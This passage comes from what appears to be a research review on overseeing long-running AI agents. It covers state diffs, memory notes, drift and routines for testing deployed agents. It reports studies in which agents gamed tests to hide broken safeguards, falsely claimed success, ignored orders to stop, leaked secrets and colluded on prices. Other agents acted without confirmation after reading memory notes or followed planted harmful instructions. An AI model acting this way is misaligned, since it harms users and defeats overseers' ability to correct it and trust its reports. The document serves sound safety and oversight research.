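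The best of the nine models tested passed 76 per cent of tasks without documentation for the services, and the worst passed 29 per cent. These figures count missed steps and unwanted changes together, so they don't show how common side effects are. The method does catch false reports of success. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to organise some files with the wrong feature, failed, and said it had finished. A grader that relied on the agent's final message would have marked the task as passed.

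APEX-Harm provides better evidence that an agent can do good work and still take unwanted actions. Yang and colleagues gave 12 models 180 tasks in finance, law and consulting, in workspaces where another participant had planted harmful instructions or scripts. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the assigned work best, with an average score of 0.877 out of 1, but also carried out the planted action in 33 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, at 8 per cent. An overseer who only checked the finished documents would have missed the harmful actions.

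Yang and colleagues graded safety with rules for 24 specific harms, such as protected information reaching a folder that the attacker can read, and used a model to judge some cases. Their rules can detect an email to the wrong person, but would miss a harm that isn't among the 24. Agent-Diff flags any change that isn't on its list of expected changes, but only inside the service's database.

Both depend on people having decided in advance what the agent should or shouldn't do. The developer who asked for more disk space supplied no such list, and the request itself called for deleting files. A diff of session 21 would list the experiment results alongside the temporary files the agent was right to delete, and the overseer would still need the developer's message from session 8 to tell which deletions were permitted.

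### Who reads the diff

A session of careful code edits may produce a diff of a few dozen lines, but a single installation command can add thousands of files, and the packages behind an ordinary web project often contain tens of thousands. Changes to memory are even harder to review. In Dong and colleagues' coding tasks, an average step changed 12.2 per cent of a process's memory, and no reviewer can make sense of that as a list of altered bytes. A process snapshot is valuable for resuming work, but a reviewer will learn little from it beyond which processes have started or stopped.

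Some filtering is fairly safe. A reviewer can usually skip a timestamp that changes on every run. If 3,000 new files have hashes that match the publisher's list for a package, the reviewer can replace those files with one line giving the package's name and version. The diff should still list anything else that changed during the installation, because many packages run their own scripts when installed.

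Leaving whole folders out of the diff is riskier, even obvious candidates such as cache folders. Python, for example, keeps compiled copies of source files in a cache. By default, it runs the compiled copy as long as the date and size recorded in it match those of the source file. Someone who alters the compiled copy can therefore change what a program does without touching the source that a reviewer would read. Deleting the cache and letting Python rebuild it is safer than excluding it from the diff.

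A reviewer can also sort the entries by how much damage they might do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether the environment offers a way to undo them, whether they affect anyone besides the user, and whether they give someone new access. By these criteria, one new login key would come before thousands of package files. Deleting the experiment results would rank high on a laptop without backups and lower on one with snapshots from which the developer could restore them. The top grade is for a series of increasingly severe actions, such as sending data out and then deleting it. A diff alone can't support that grade because it doesn't record the outgoing message or the order of events within the interval.

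Compiled programs are difficult to review even when the list of changes is short. The diff may show only that a library has changed, and the new version may be two megabytes of machine code. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux. The attacker had hidden the malicious code in binary files that looked like test data. Anyone comparing the new release with the old one could have seen that those files were new, but would have had no reason to suspect them. Freund found the back door after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

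If the publisher's build of a library is reproducible, a reviewer can rebuild it from source and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the reviewer only has to read the source. A binary cache that an agent has filled over several weeks may have no declared inputs to rebuild it from, so discarding it and starting again may take less work than working out what is in it.

The agent's memory is the easiest part of the diff to read, since it usually consists of short notes in plain English. A reviewer could read the note from session 8 in a few seconds. But the note's effect depends on how the model responds to it, so a reviewer who understands every word may still not be able to predict what the agent will do the next time somebody asks for a clean-up.

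## The case for testing an agent together with its memory

If nobody can predict a note's effect by reading it, an overseer can load the note, give the agent a task and see what happens. Supporters of this approach think records and snapshots leave out what the overseer most wants to know, which is how the agent behaves in the state they describe. Developers' pre-release tests don't show this either, because they use a new agent with nothing in its memory.

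### What a test of a new agent measures

A test before release starts every run from the agent's initial state, so it estimates how likely the agent is to do something unacceptable when it receives a given request in that state. After sessions of real use have changed the agent's state, the probability that matters is how likely it is to do something unacceptable when it receives the same request in its current state. Passing the test puts no upper limit on that probability, which is also the main argument for resetting the agent to its initial state.

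A tester can get from one to the other by assuming that accumulated state makes little difference, or by measuring the difference:

Δ(x, t) = f(x, s(t)) − f(x, s(0))

To measure how accumulated state affects an agent's behavior, the tester runs the same request with and without that state. Each user's agent builds up a different state, so a measurement on one user's agent may not hold for another's.

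### Notes from harmless chores

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that Δ can be large. Its main experiment resembles session 8 on the developer's laptop, when the developer told the agent to stop asking before it removed temporary files. Agents carried out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note in its memory.

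Liang and colleagues then loaded the note into a new session and gave the agent one of 200 simulated high-stakes tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life. In each task, an agent that looked at the environment would find a reason to check with the user first. For comparison, they ran the same tasks with no memory and with the raw transcript of the chore instead of the note. The table shows how often five Claude models acted without asking, averaged over the 200 tasks.

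| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

In one task, a user asks the agent to apply the month-end payment settings, which would send about 1.2 million dollars to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs without memory, but applied the settings in all ten when its memory held a note from a task where it had deleted some benchmark results. The notes also led agents to skip optional safety checks they could have run without bothering anyone.

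These results are a problem for an overseer who relies on reading the memory. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how much permission each note appeared to give. Notes with narrow ratings still led to unsafe actions in 79.1 per cent of runs, compared with 86.0 per cent for the broadest notes. Raw transcripts, which nobody had reworded, also raised the rate of unsafe actions. So even if a provenance record confirmed that every line in the memory was genuine, the agent could still apply a line where it doesn't belong.

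Agents can also misapply a procedure they have learned. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions repairing out-of-date software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that let an unknown user delete data. Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault in 3.2 per cent of runs without memory and in 82.3 per cent with its own notes. It usually changed the expected result to match the faulty output, so a reviewer looking for deleted tests would not have noticed the change.

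Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, changed little in either experiment, which may mean that better models will learn to stay within a note's limits. The other models fit that pattern less well. On 348 coding tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification, notes raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29 to 74 per cent, but raised that of the weaker Sonnet 4.6 by only four percentage points. GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, hid broken safeguards in 96 per cent of runs with notes and 36 per cent without.

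### Months of ordinary memory

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues studied slower accumulation in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). They first ran an email assistant through 1,867 real messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Safety violations mounted whether or not the assistant had memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company's crisis deepened. Counting failures over time therefore can't separate the effect of memory from that of harder tasks.

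They solved this by freezing the memory. They rebuilt it from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and each time gave the assistant the same 40 requests without letting it save anything. They also ran each request with no memory, and attributed a failure to memory only if the run with memory was unsafe, the run without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the assistant had retrieved.

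The tests covered eight memory systems, using the Enron emails and two invented workplaces with about 4,000 interactions each. In the invented workplaces, failure rates rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for systems that searched widely through old memories. The rate for a system that favoured recent messages mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. In one failure, the memory contained a summary of two colleagues' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, and the assistant promised a third employee £20,000.

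The reported failure rates are too high. People who checked a sample by hand agreed with only 81 of the 161 failures that the automated judge had blamed on memory. The test requests were also deliberately difficult, drawn from cases where at least one system had failed in a trial run. The rise in failures as memory builds up is more believable, because the judge's errors didn't depend on the amount of memory, and randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The trend also usually remained after the order of past interactions was shuffled.

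In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted fake passwords on machines used by coding agents, then searched everything the agents produced for those passwords, so no judge was needed. Each agent had a workflow note of its own in memory, surrounded by varying amounts of routine conversation. None of the seven combinations of model and agent program exposed a password in 20 tasks when no conversation was added, but they did so in 10 to 35 per cent of tasks with 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of it. The added conversation was unrelated to the tasks, so length alone may partly explain the increase. Twenty tasks is also a small sample, so each extra failure adds five percentage points.

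Memory of a user's opinions and habits can also make an agent more sycophantic, so that it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 sycophancy cases. Without memory, the models failed in 19.3 per cent of cases. With memory, they failed in 37.5 to 44.9 per cent according to the paper's summary, depending on which of four memory systems they used, although the individual results average slightly higher, at 39.8 to 45.1 per cent. The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 2.5 to at most 8.5 per cent, while that of the small model Qwen-3-8B rose from 30.5 to as much as 90 per cent.

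Zhang and colleagues used 105 further cases to test whether a remembered trait, such as impatience, would lead an agent to weaken a safety setting when it used a tool. The average failure rate across the six models rose from 38.6 per cent to between 61 and 76 per cent. The paper's introduction gives the starting figure as 5.1 per cent, which its results table doesn't support.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let agents decide what to save. They ran 1,600 tasks on each of 16 models in two agent programs. A user made a questionable claim in one chat, and in a later chat the agent answered questions to which the claim could be relevant. The agents relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where they had saved it and 35.6 per cent where they hadn't. Part of that gap may exist because agents save the claims they already find persuasive. The newest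 models did much better overall, with failure rates of 13 to 15 per cent for GPT-6-Sol, compared with 53 to 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

### Tools and skills that agents write for themselves

Agents also accumulate programs. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, it could reuse the tool where security mattered, such as on an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. The second task ended unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. In just over half of these, the tool was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent had used a sound tool carelessly.

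The experiment shows that agents write and reuse unsafe tools, but that figure has no baseline, so it doesn't show that keeping the tools made the agents less safe. An agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made the same mistake.

Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it worked through three rounds of bug fixing and saved the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code beforehand, and 54.4 per cent with the saved strategies loaded. Adding a line that told it to treat its memories only as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

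*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for procedures that agents write themselves. Its agents saved skills, which are written instructions for repeating a kind of task. Every task began on a new machine with an empty conversation, so only the skills could carry anything from one task to the next. An agent completed 18 tasks, half of which led to something harmful, and then three harmless ones. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save the method as the standard one. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent includes the leak.

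The experiment covered 21 combinations of agent program and learning method, all using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 later did harm in the final tasks. Agents that saved no skills did almost no harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. Most of the harm therefore came from bad experience that agents carried over from earlier sessions, even though the machine was rebuilt before every task.

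### A routine for testing a working agent

An operator could adapt the frozen-memory experiments into a routine test for a deployed agent. At regular intervals, the operator copies the agent's memory, skills and settings into an isolated environment with simulated versions of outside services, such as the company's bank. The agent then responds to a fixed set of probes, which are test requests for which the operator knows what an unsafe response would look like. Every probe starts from the same copy and can't write to the live memory. The operator also runs the probes without the accumulated memory and uses the difference between the two sets of results as an estimate of Δ.

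The probes should cover more than the agent's usual work, because the failures Liang and colleagues found occurred when a note from one kind of task influenced another. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds privacy leaks, out-of-date memories, and attacker influence that lasts from one session to the next to the list of things to test.

A single later test is not enough, because the effect of memory can appear suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. An operator who tested it only at round 50 would have approved it, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

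The effect can also grow and then shrink. Opus 4.8 hid broken safeguards in 8 per cent of runs after five test-repair sessions, 41 per cent after ten and 18 per cent after fifteen. Each figure is based on only six sequences of notes, so some of the variation may be chance, but the pattern is a poor basis for extrapolation. Comparisons between products can also change with time. *Ground Truth First* (2026), which followed the memories of six users, found that the ranking of two memory designs had reversed by week nine.

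Evaluators should probe an agent again whenever it gains a tool, because the tool changes what the agent can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email. Testing the new tool alone isn't enough, because tools that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination (*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with harmless memories that do damage when the agent retrieves them together.

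### What the routine costs for one agent

An office assistant might handle 4,000 requests and acquire ten new tools over that period. Testers could give it 40 probes after every 200 requests, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

| Test | Runs |
|---|---|
| 40 probes with memory at each of 20 checkpoints | 800 |
| The same probes without memory, once | 40 |
| 40 probes with and without each of ten new tools | 800 |
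| Total | 1,640 |

If a probe takes about as much computing as an ordinary request, testing adds 41 per cent to the cost of running the assistant. At an assumed 50 cents per run, that comes to 820 dollars, not counting the work of writing the probes, building the imitation services and checking the results. The baseline needs only one round of testing as long as the model and the harness stay the same.

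Even if all 40 runs pass, the failure rate on requests of that kind could still be about 7 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the operator needs about 300 runs at each checkpoint, or 6,000 in total, which is more than the assistant's real workload. According to *MemRiskBench* (2026), testers facing rising costs often run only a fifth of a benchmark and tend to miss rare, severe failures. If the operator chooses eight of the 40 probes at random, a failure that only one probe can reveal has an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed.

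The developer's laptop is a harder case because running 40 probes after each of the 21 sessions would take far more work than the sessions themselves. Testing after the package installation in session 3, and then after sessions 5, 10, 15 and 20, would take 200 runs with memory and 40 without. The test after session 10 would include the note from session 8 and happen eleven sessions before the agent deleted the experiment results.

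The routine's chance of catching the problem would have depended on the model and the probes. If five of the 40 probes involved a risky deletion and the agent reacted to the note as strongly as Sonnet 4.6 did, it would almost certainly have failed at least one. For an agent with Fable 5's failure rate of about 5 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would be 23 per cent. Few individual users would go to this trouble, so the routine is better suited to a company whose staff share one assistant than to a person with a private one.

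### Invented histories and useful memories

Most of this evidence comes from histories that researchers made up. Liang and colleagues scripted the chores and designed every high-stakes task to fall outside the note's proper scope, and they say their results don't measure how often such failures happen in real use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* makes the same point about research on agent memory in general. The Enron emails are an exception, and failure rates with them were lower but still rose as memory grew. The experiments are good evidence that a test with an empty memory can miss a large effect, but poor evidence about how many agents in service have the problem. That uncertainty is partly an argument for testing those agents with their own memories.

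A further objection is that a test designed to find harm will make memory look worse than it is. People give agents memory because it helps. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents that learned from earlier web tasks gradually overtook agents without memory. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, saved skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) found that retrieving memories increased both the benefit and the risk, so the two can be hard to separate.

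An operator who wiped the memory after every failed probe would therefore lose much of the memory's value. Filtering can sometimes work better. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that blocks memories unsuited to the current request. On OpenClaw with an older model, GPT-4o-mini, it reduced leaks of unrelated personal information from 27.0 to 3.5 per cent, while the score on a test of useful recall rose slightly. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, a filter for unsafe skills cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but it also reduced the share of those tasks that the agents completed from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. Operators should include ordinary work among the probes so that they can see how a filter affects both harm and usefulness.

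The agent may also recognise a probe as a test. Recent models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial, and a model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than usual, or less carefully because it thinks nothing is at stake. Comparing the results with probes run without memory doesn't fully solve this. If suspicion makes the agent cautious in both conditions, the two rates will be similar and the operator will wrongly conclude that the memory is harmless. Extra caution can't easily explain the large increases that Liang and colleagues found, but it could explain a result that shows little or no increase.

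Memory may make it easier for an agent to recognise a probe. An agent with six weeks of notes about one developer's code has good reason to be suspicious when somebody asks it to change a hospital's payment settings. The operator can make probes more convincing by taking requests from the agent's past work and changing one detail, such as putting the only copy of some results in a folder that the user wants to clear. Keeping probes out of the live memory also helps, because an agent that had saved notes on last month's probes could recognise this month's.

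## Whether long sessions make agents drift

Tests with frozen memories show that stored notes can make an agent less careful, but they don't measure the effect of a run's length. An overseer choosing between the four positions needs to know both effects. Clearing old notes should help if they cause the change, but if long tasks fail only because they give the agent more chances to make a mistake, clearing the notes will just force it to relearn the project.

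People use the word drift for three different problems. An agent's errors may compound, so that a long task fails even though the agent is as reliable at the last step as at the first. Its goal may shift, so that it works towards something the user didn't ask for. Or it may stop following an instruction it used to follow. Compounding involves no change in behaviour, but it can look like one. Suppose the developer's coding agent had a constant 1 per cent chance per session of deleting something important. Over 21 sessions, it would have a 19 per cent chance of doing so at least once. So the loss of the experiment results during session 21 isn't enough to show that six weeks of work had changed the agent.

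"Length" can also mean several things. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether information carries over to later steps or sessions. An agent with a short context can complete a very long task if its harness summarises heavily, and an agent with a huge context may retain nothing in its next session.

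### Small errors over many steps

In the simplest account of compounding, an agent gets each step right with probability r, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success over H dependent steps is then

success = r^H

At 99 per cent reliability per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent, it does so about 90 per cent of the time (0.999^100). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate the length of task that an agent completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln r steps, where r is the reliability per step. This length is about 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so two agents that score almost the same on a one-step test can differ tenfold in the length of task they complete half the time.

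*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared the formula with the results of 10,664 attempts by nine language models. In three kinds of task, the model received a series of operations, such as changes to account balances, and had to report a result at the end. In a fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. The formula's curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Success on the fourth task fell quickly as the chain got longer.

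| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

All of these figures are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per cell, so each is a rough estimate. But some of the curves fall faster than they would if reliability per step were constant. At constant reliability, an agent that completes eight steps 87 per cent of the time would complete 16 about 75 per cent of the time, but the observed rate was 13 per cent. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long attempts to 44 per cent in the last third. The agents might have become less reliable, or earlier mistakes might simply have caused later steps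 to fail.

The paper's projections to longer tasks are harder to accept. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 per cent success over eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2 per cent.

### Shorter contexts and faulty histories

To find the cause of the decline, Mittal gave models the same operations in three ways: one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history and a carried-over record of the current state, or all at once in a single message. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent with the full history, 50 per cent with the shortened history, and 33 per cent with the single message. The difference between the full history and the single message was not statistically significant. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

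The experiment gives good reason not to cut the context in the hope of making an agent more reliable. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because shortening the history changed what the model could read as well as how much. A model with the full history can recalculate a balance from the original payments, but a model with only the carried-over balance can't find a mistake in it.

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of a session's length separately from the effect of earlier mistakes. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even if it started from a wrong total. They also edited the model's earlier answers to control what share were wrong. Most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were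 correct, so length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy at the same turn fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models handled 100 turns almost perfectly with a correct history, but mistakes in it still lowered their accuracy.

Removing old turns helped in this task, the opposite of Mittal's result. Keeping a running total requires only the latest total, so the older turns could only add bad examples. So whether a shorter context helps depends on what the harness removes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong.

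A wrong value can also persist without making the agent visibly worse. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, number 400 records and flag duplicates. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to the number in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. An overseer checking each step against the one before would have seen the count rise by one every time. When Serval put the correct number in front of each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

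Other parts of the same task did get worse with time. The model wrongly flagged one of 3,860 new records as a duplicate before step 200, and 39 of 3,740 after it. By then the run had lasted longer, the context was longer, and there were more old records to confuse with new ones. Serval says the design can't separate these causes.

### What current models manage

Most of the models Mittal tested date from 2024, and all the tasks were synthetic, so the collapse within 16 steps is weak evidence about the agents people use now. By 2025, reasoning models could already handle much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, couldn't manage more than six.

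Results on realistic work are more modest. The November 2026 results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) show that Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solved 40 per cent of 30 Android programming tasks, with a margin of error from 24 to 56 per cent. A full set took about 71 hours, or 2.4 hours per task. The average attempt was 81 per cent complete. Compounding errors would produce this gap between partial and full completion, since one remaining fault is enough to fail a task, but so would one hard part in each task.

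Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. This shows that long runs can succeed, but an overseer would also need to know how many such runs were attempted and whether the agent made mistakes at the same rate in the last hour as in the first.

### Agents that change goals

An agent's goal can shift even when it carries out every step competently. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as profit, while emails and news stories promoted another, such as lower carbon emissions. Drift was scored from 0, meaning the agent invested as it did without this pressure, to 1, the maximum possible. Agents with a plain instruction to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Nearly all the drift disappeared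 when a more forceful instruction told them to ignore emissions completely.

In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which invested new money correctly in all 240 runs, sometimes failed to sell shares left over from the first phase. The other models were also worse at selling old shares than at choosing the right new ones. An agent can therefore follow its current goal without undoing what it did for an earlier one.

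Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the first phase caused the drift. They replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own actions with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these meaningless examples, which suggests that the models were copying their apparent past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

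Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with newer models. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but the newer models essentially did not. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

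This is the best evidence that inherited state can cause goal drift, because the same models kept to their goal over a similar number of steps with their own histories. But all these handovers used the same GPT-4o mini run, and the new model inherited a portfolio of the wrong shares as well as a transcript. Unclear instructions also explained some of the drift, because GPT-5 mini did much better when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. In a simulated emergency department, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered fully from a bad handover.

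In real work, the user may want the agent to change direction. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence with one that pursues a misreading of its orders. It finds no standard test that can distinguish the two. In the simulated fund, researchers avoid this problem by giving the agent two incompatible goals and specifying which one is right.

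### Rules that lose their hold

An agent can keep its goal and still stop following a rule. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents worked through 12 requests in random order, under a rule in the project's instruction file. One rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, but comments in the code gave security reasons for checking again. When only deliberate violations were counted, GPT-5 mini followed this rule in every run at first and broke it in every run by the ninth request.

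The random order rules out the possibility that later requests were harder. But by the ninth request, the agent had also read more comments, so the experiment can't show whether the number of steps or the repeated persuasion made it more likely to break the rule. Persuasion clearly mattered, because GPT-5 mini almost always broke a rule against anonymising user data when the comments demanded privacy, but almost never did when nobody argued against the rule. In these cases the agent moved towards the safer option, which an overseer might welcome. But Grok Code Fast 1 exported user records without anonymising them, although its instructions forbade this.

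In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) use "safety drift" to mean a mismatch between what an agent says and what it does, rather than a change over a long session. They describe an agent that refused to delete a patient's record, then repeatedly read the file and tried to run code that would remove the record. Their measure compares an agent's words with its actions over a whole episode of at most ten turns, and they state that it doesn't directly measure change over time.

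How to correct drift depends on whether the instruction is still in the agent's context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between agents whose goal has disappeared from later contexts and agents that still have the goal in context but no longer connect it to the right object. An instruction can disappear when a summary omits it, for example. Restoring the missing text can fix only the first problem.

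### A year with a vending machine

Another study, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), had agents run a small business for months of simulated time. Each agent started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. A typical run used about 25 million tokens, but the model could see only the latest 30,000, along with any notes it looked up.

Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually because of a small mistake about the state of the world. For example, an agent read that a delivery would arrive on a certain date, assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, and got an error when it tried to stock the machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then declared the business closed and reported the continuing two-dollar fee to the FBI as a crime. Agents could recover, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, but more than 800 messages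 later it reread an email, worked out that the goods had arrived, and started selling again.

If a full context had caused these collapses, they should have come soon after the context reached its 30,000-token limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after that point on average, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between when the context filled and when sales stopped was 0.167, but with so few points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. The long delays are better evidence against a full context as the cause, because the context had stopped growing weeks before sales stopped. Length may still have contributed, since in a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could see 10,000.

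Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current, harder edition, which simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries and averages scores over five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a competitive version, focusing mainly on price-fixing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, 11,182 dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2,218 dollars in net worth in the first edition, though the two simulations differ too much for a direct comparison. An average can hide an occasional collapse, but agents that often gave up in the first few weeks would be unlikely to earn as much as Claude Opus 5 did.

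### A projected fall of 42 per cent

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a simulation in which task success falls from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent when agents drift, a relative fall of 42 per cent. The study modelled 847 workflows, some with more than a thousand interactions, using assumed behavioural characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models. It did not measure live agents, so the result, which the paper's table labels "projected", shows what would happen if agents behaved as the simulation assumes.

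The small p-values show that the difference between simulated groups is unlikely to be random noise in the simulation, but not that real agents differ in the same way. Part of the comparison is also circular. Rath classifies systems as drifting with an index that includes how often people have to intervene, then reports that drifting systems need more than three times as many interventions. The index could still be useful if someone applied it to the logs of real agents.

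### Separating steps, length and content

The experiments with live models each leave some possible causes tangled together.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What changed together |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Share of wrong answers in the history | Number of steps and length, when the history was correct |
| Mittal | Number of steps and form of the history | Length and content, when the history was shortened |
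| Menon and colleagues | Which model produced the earlier steps | Transcript and portfolio |
| Saebo and colleagues | Presence of persuasive comments | Number of steps, length and amount of persuasion |
| Backlund and Petersson | How much text the agent could see | Number of steps and content of the agent's state |

The evidence for a separate effect is strongest for content, because Sinha and colleagues changed the content while keeping the number of turns fixed. More steps always mean more chances to fail, but they can make the next step less reliable only by changing something the agent reads or acts on. This is because a model's weights don't normally change during a run, so step 200 can differ from step 20 only through the context, the stored state or the outside world.

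An experiment could separate all three by testing that next step. Researchers would run many agents on a task with checkable answers, such as bookkeeping, and take full snapshots after 20 and 200 steps. From each snapshot, they would make versions with 20,000 and 200,000 tokens of context by removing finished work or adding unrelated text. They would then make two copies of each version, one with the agent's mistakes left in and one with them corrected in entries of the same length. That gives eight conditions, and every copy would receive the same next request.

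The researchers would need about 4,600 attempts in total to detect a rise in errors from 1 to 2 per cent, since each attempt counts towards all three comparisons. Each attempt would be short because it starts from a snapshot, but the snapshots should come from many separate runs so that one odd history doesn't dominate the results. The researchers should also try several kinds of added text. In Serval's experiment, a block of irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in all 20 runs, although it lengthened the prompt by only about 14 per cent at step 100.

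If errors rose with context length, the harness could start new contexts more often. If they rose with uncorrected mistakes, someone would have to find and correct them, because a new context that loads the same notes would still contain them. If neither mattered, long runs would fail more often only because they have more steps at which to fail, and more checks between steps would help more than a reset. If step 200 still produced more errors than step 20 after the researchers had matched everything else, the snapshots must have missed some of the state.

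## Whether an agent's own notes and summaries can serve as evidence

Much of what an overseer finds on a long-running agent's machine is text that a model wrote, such as progress files, memory notes, and summaries that replace old conversation. The overseer has to decide how far to trust these texts as a record of what the user said and what the agent did.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue told it twice to stop, then ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

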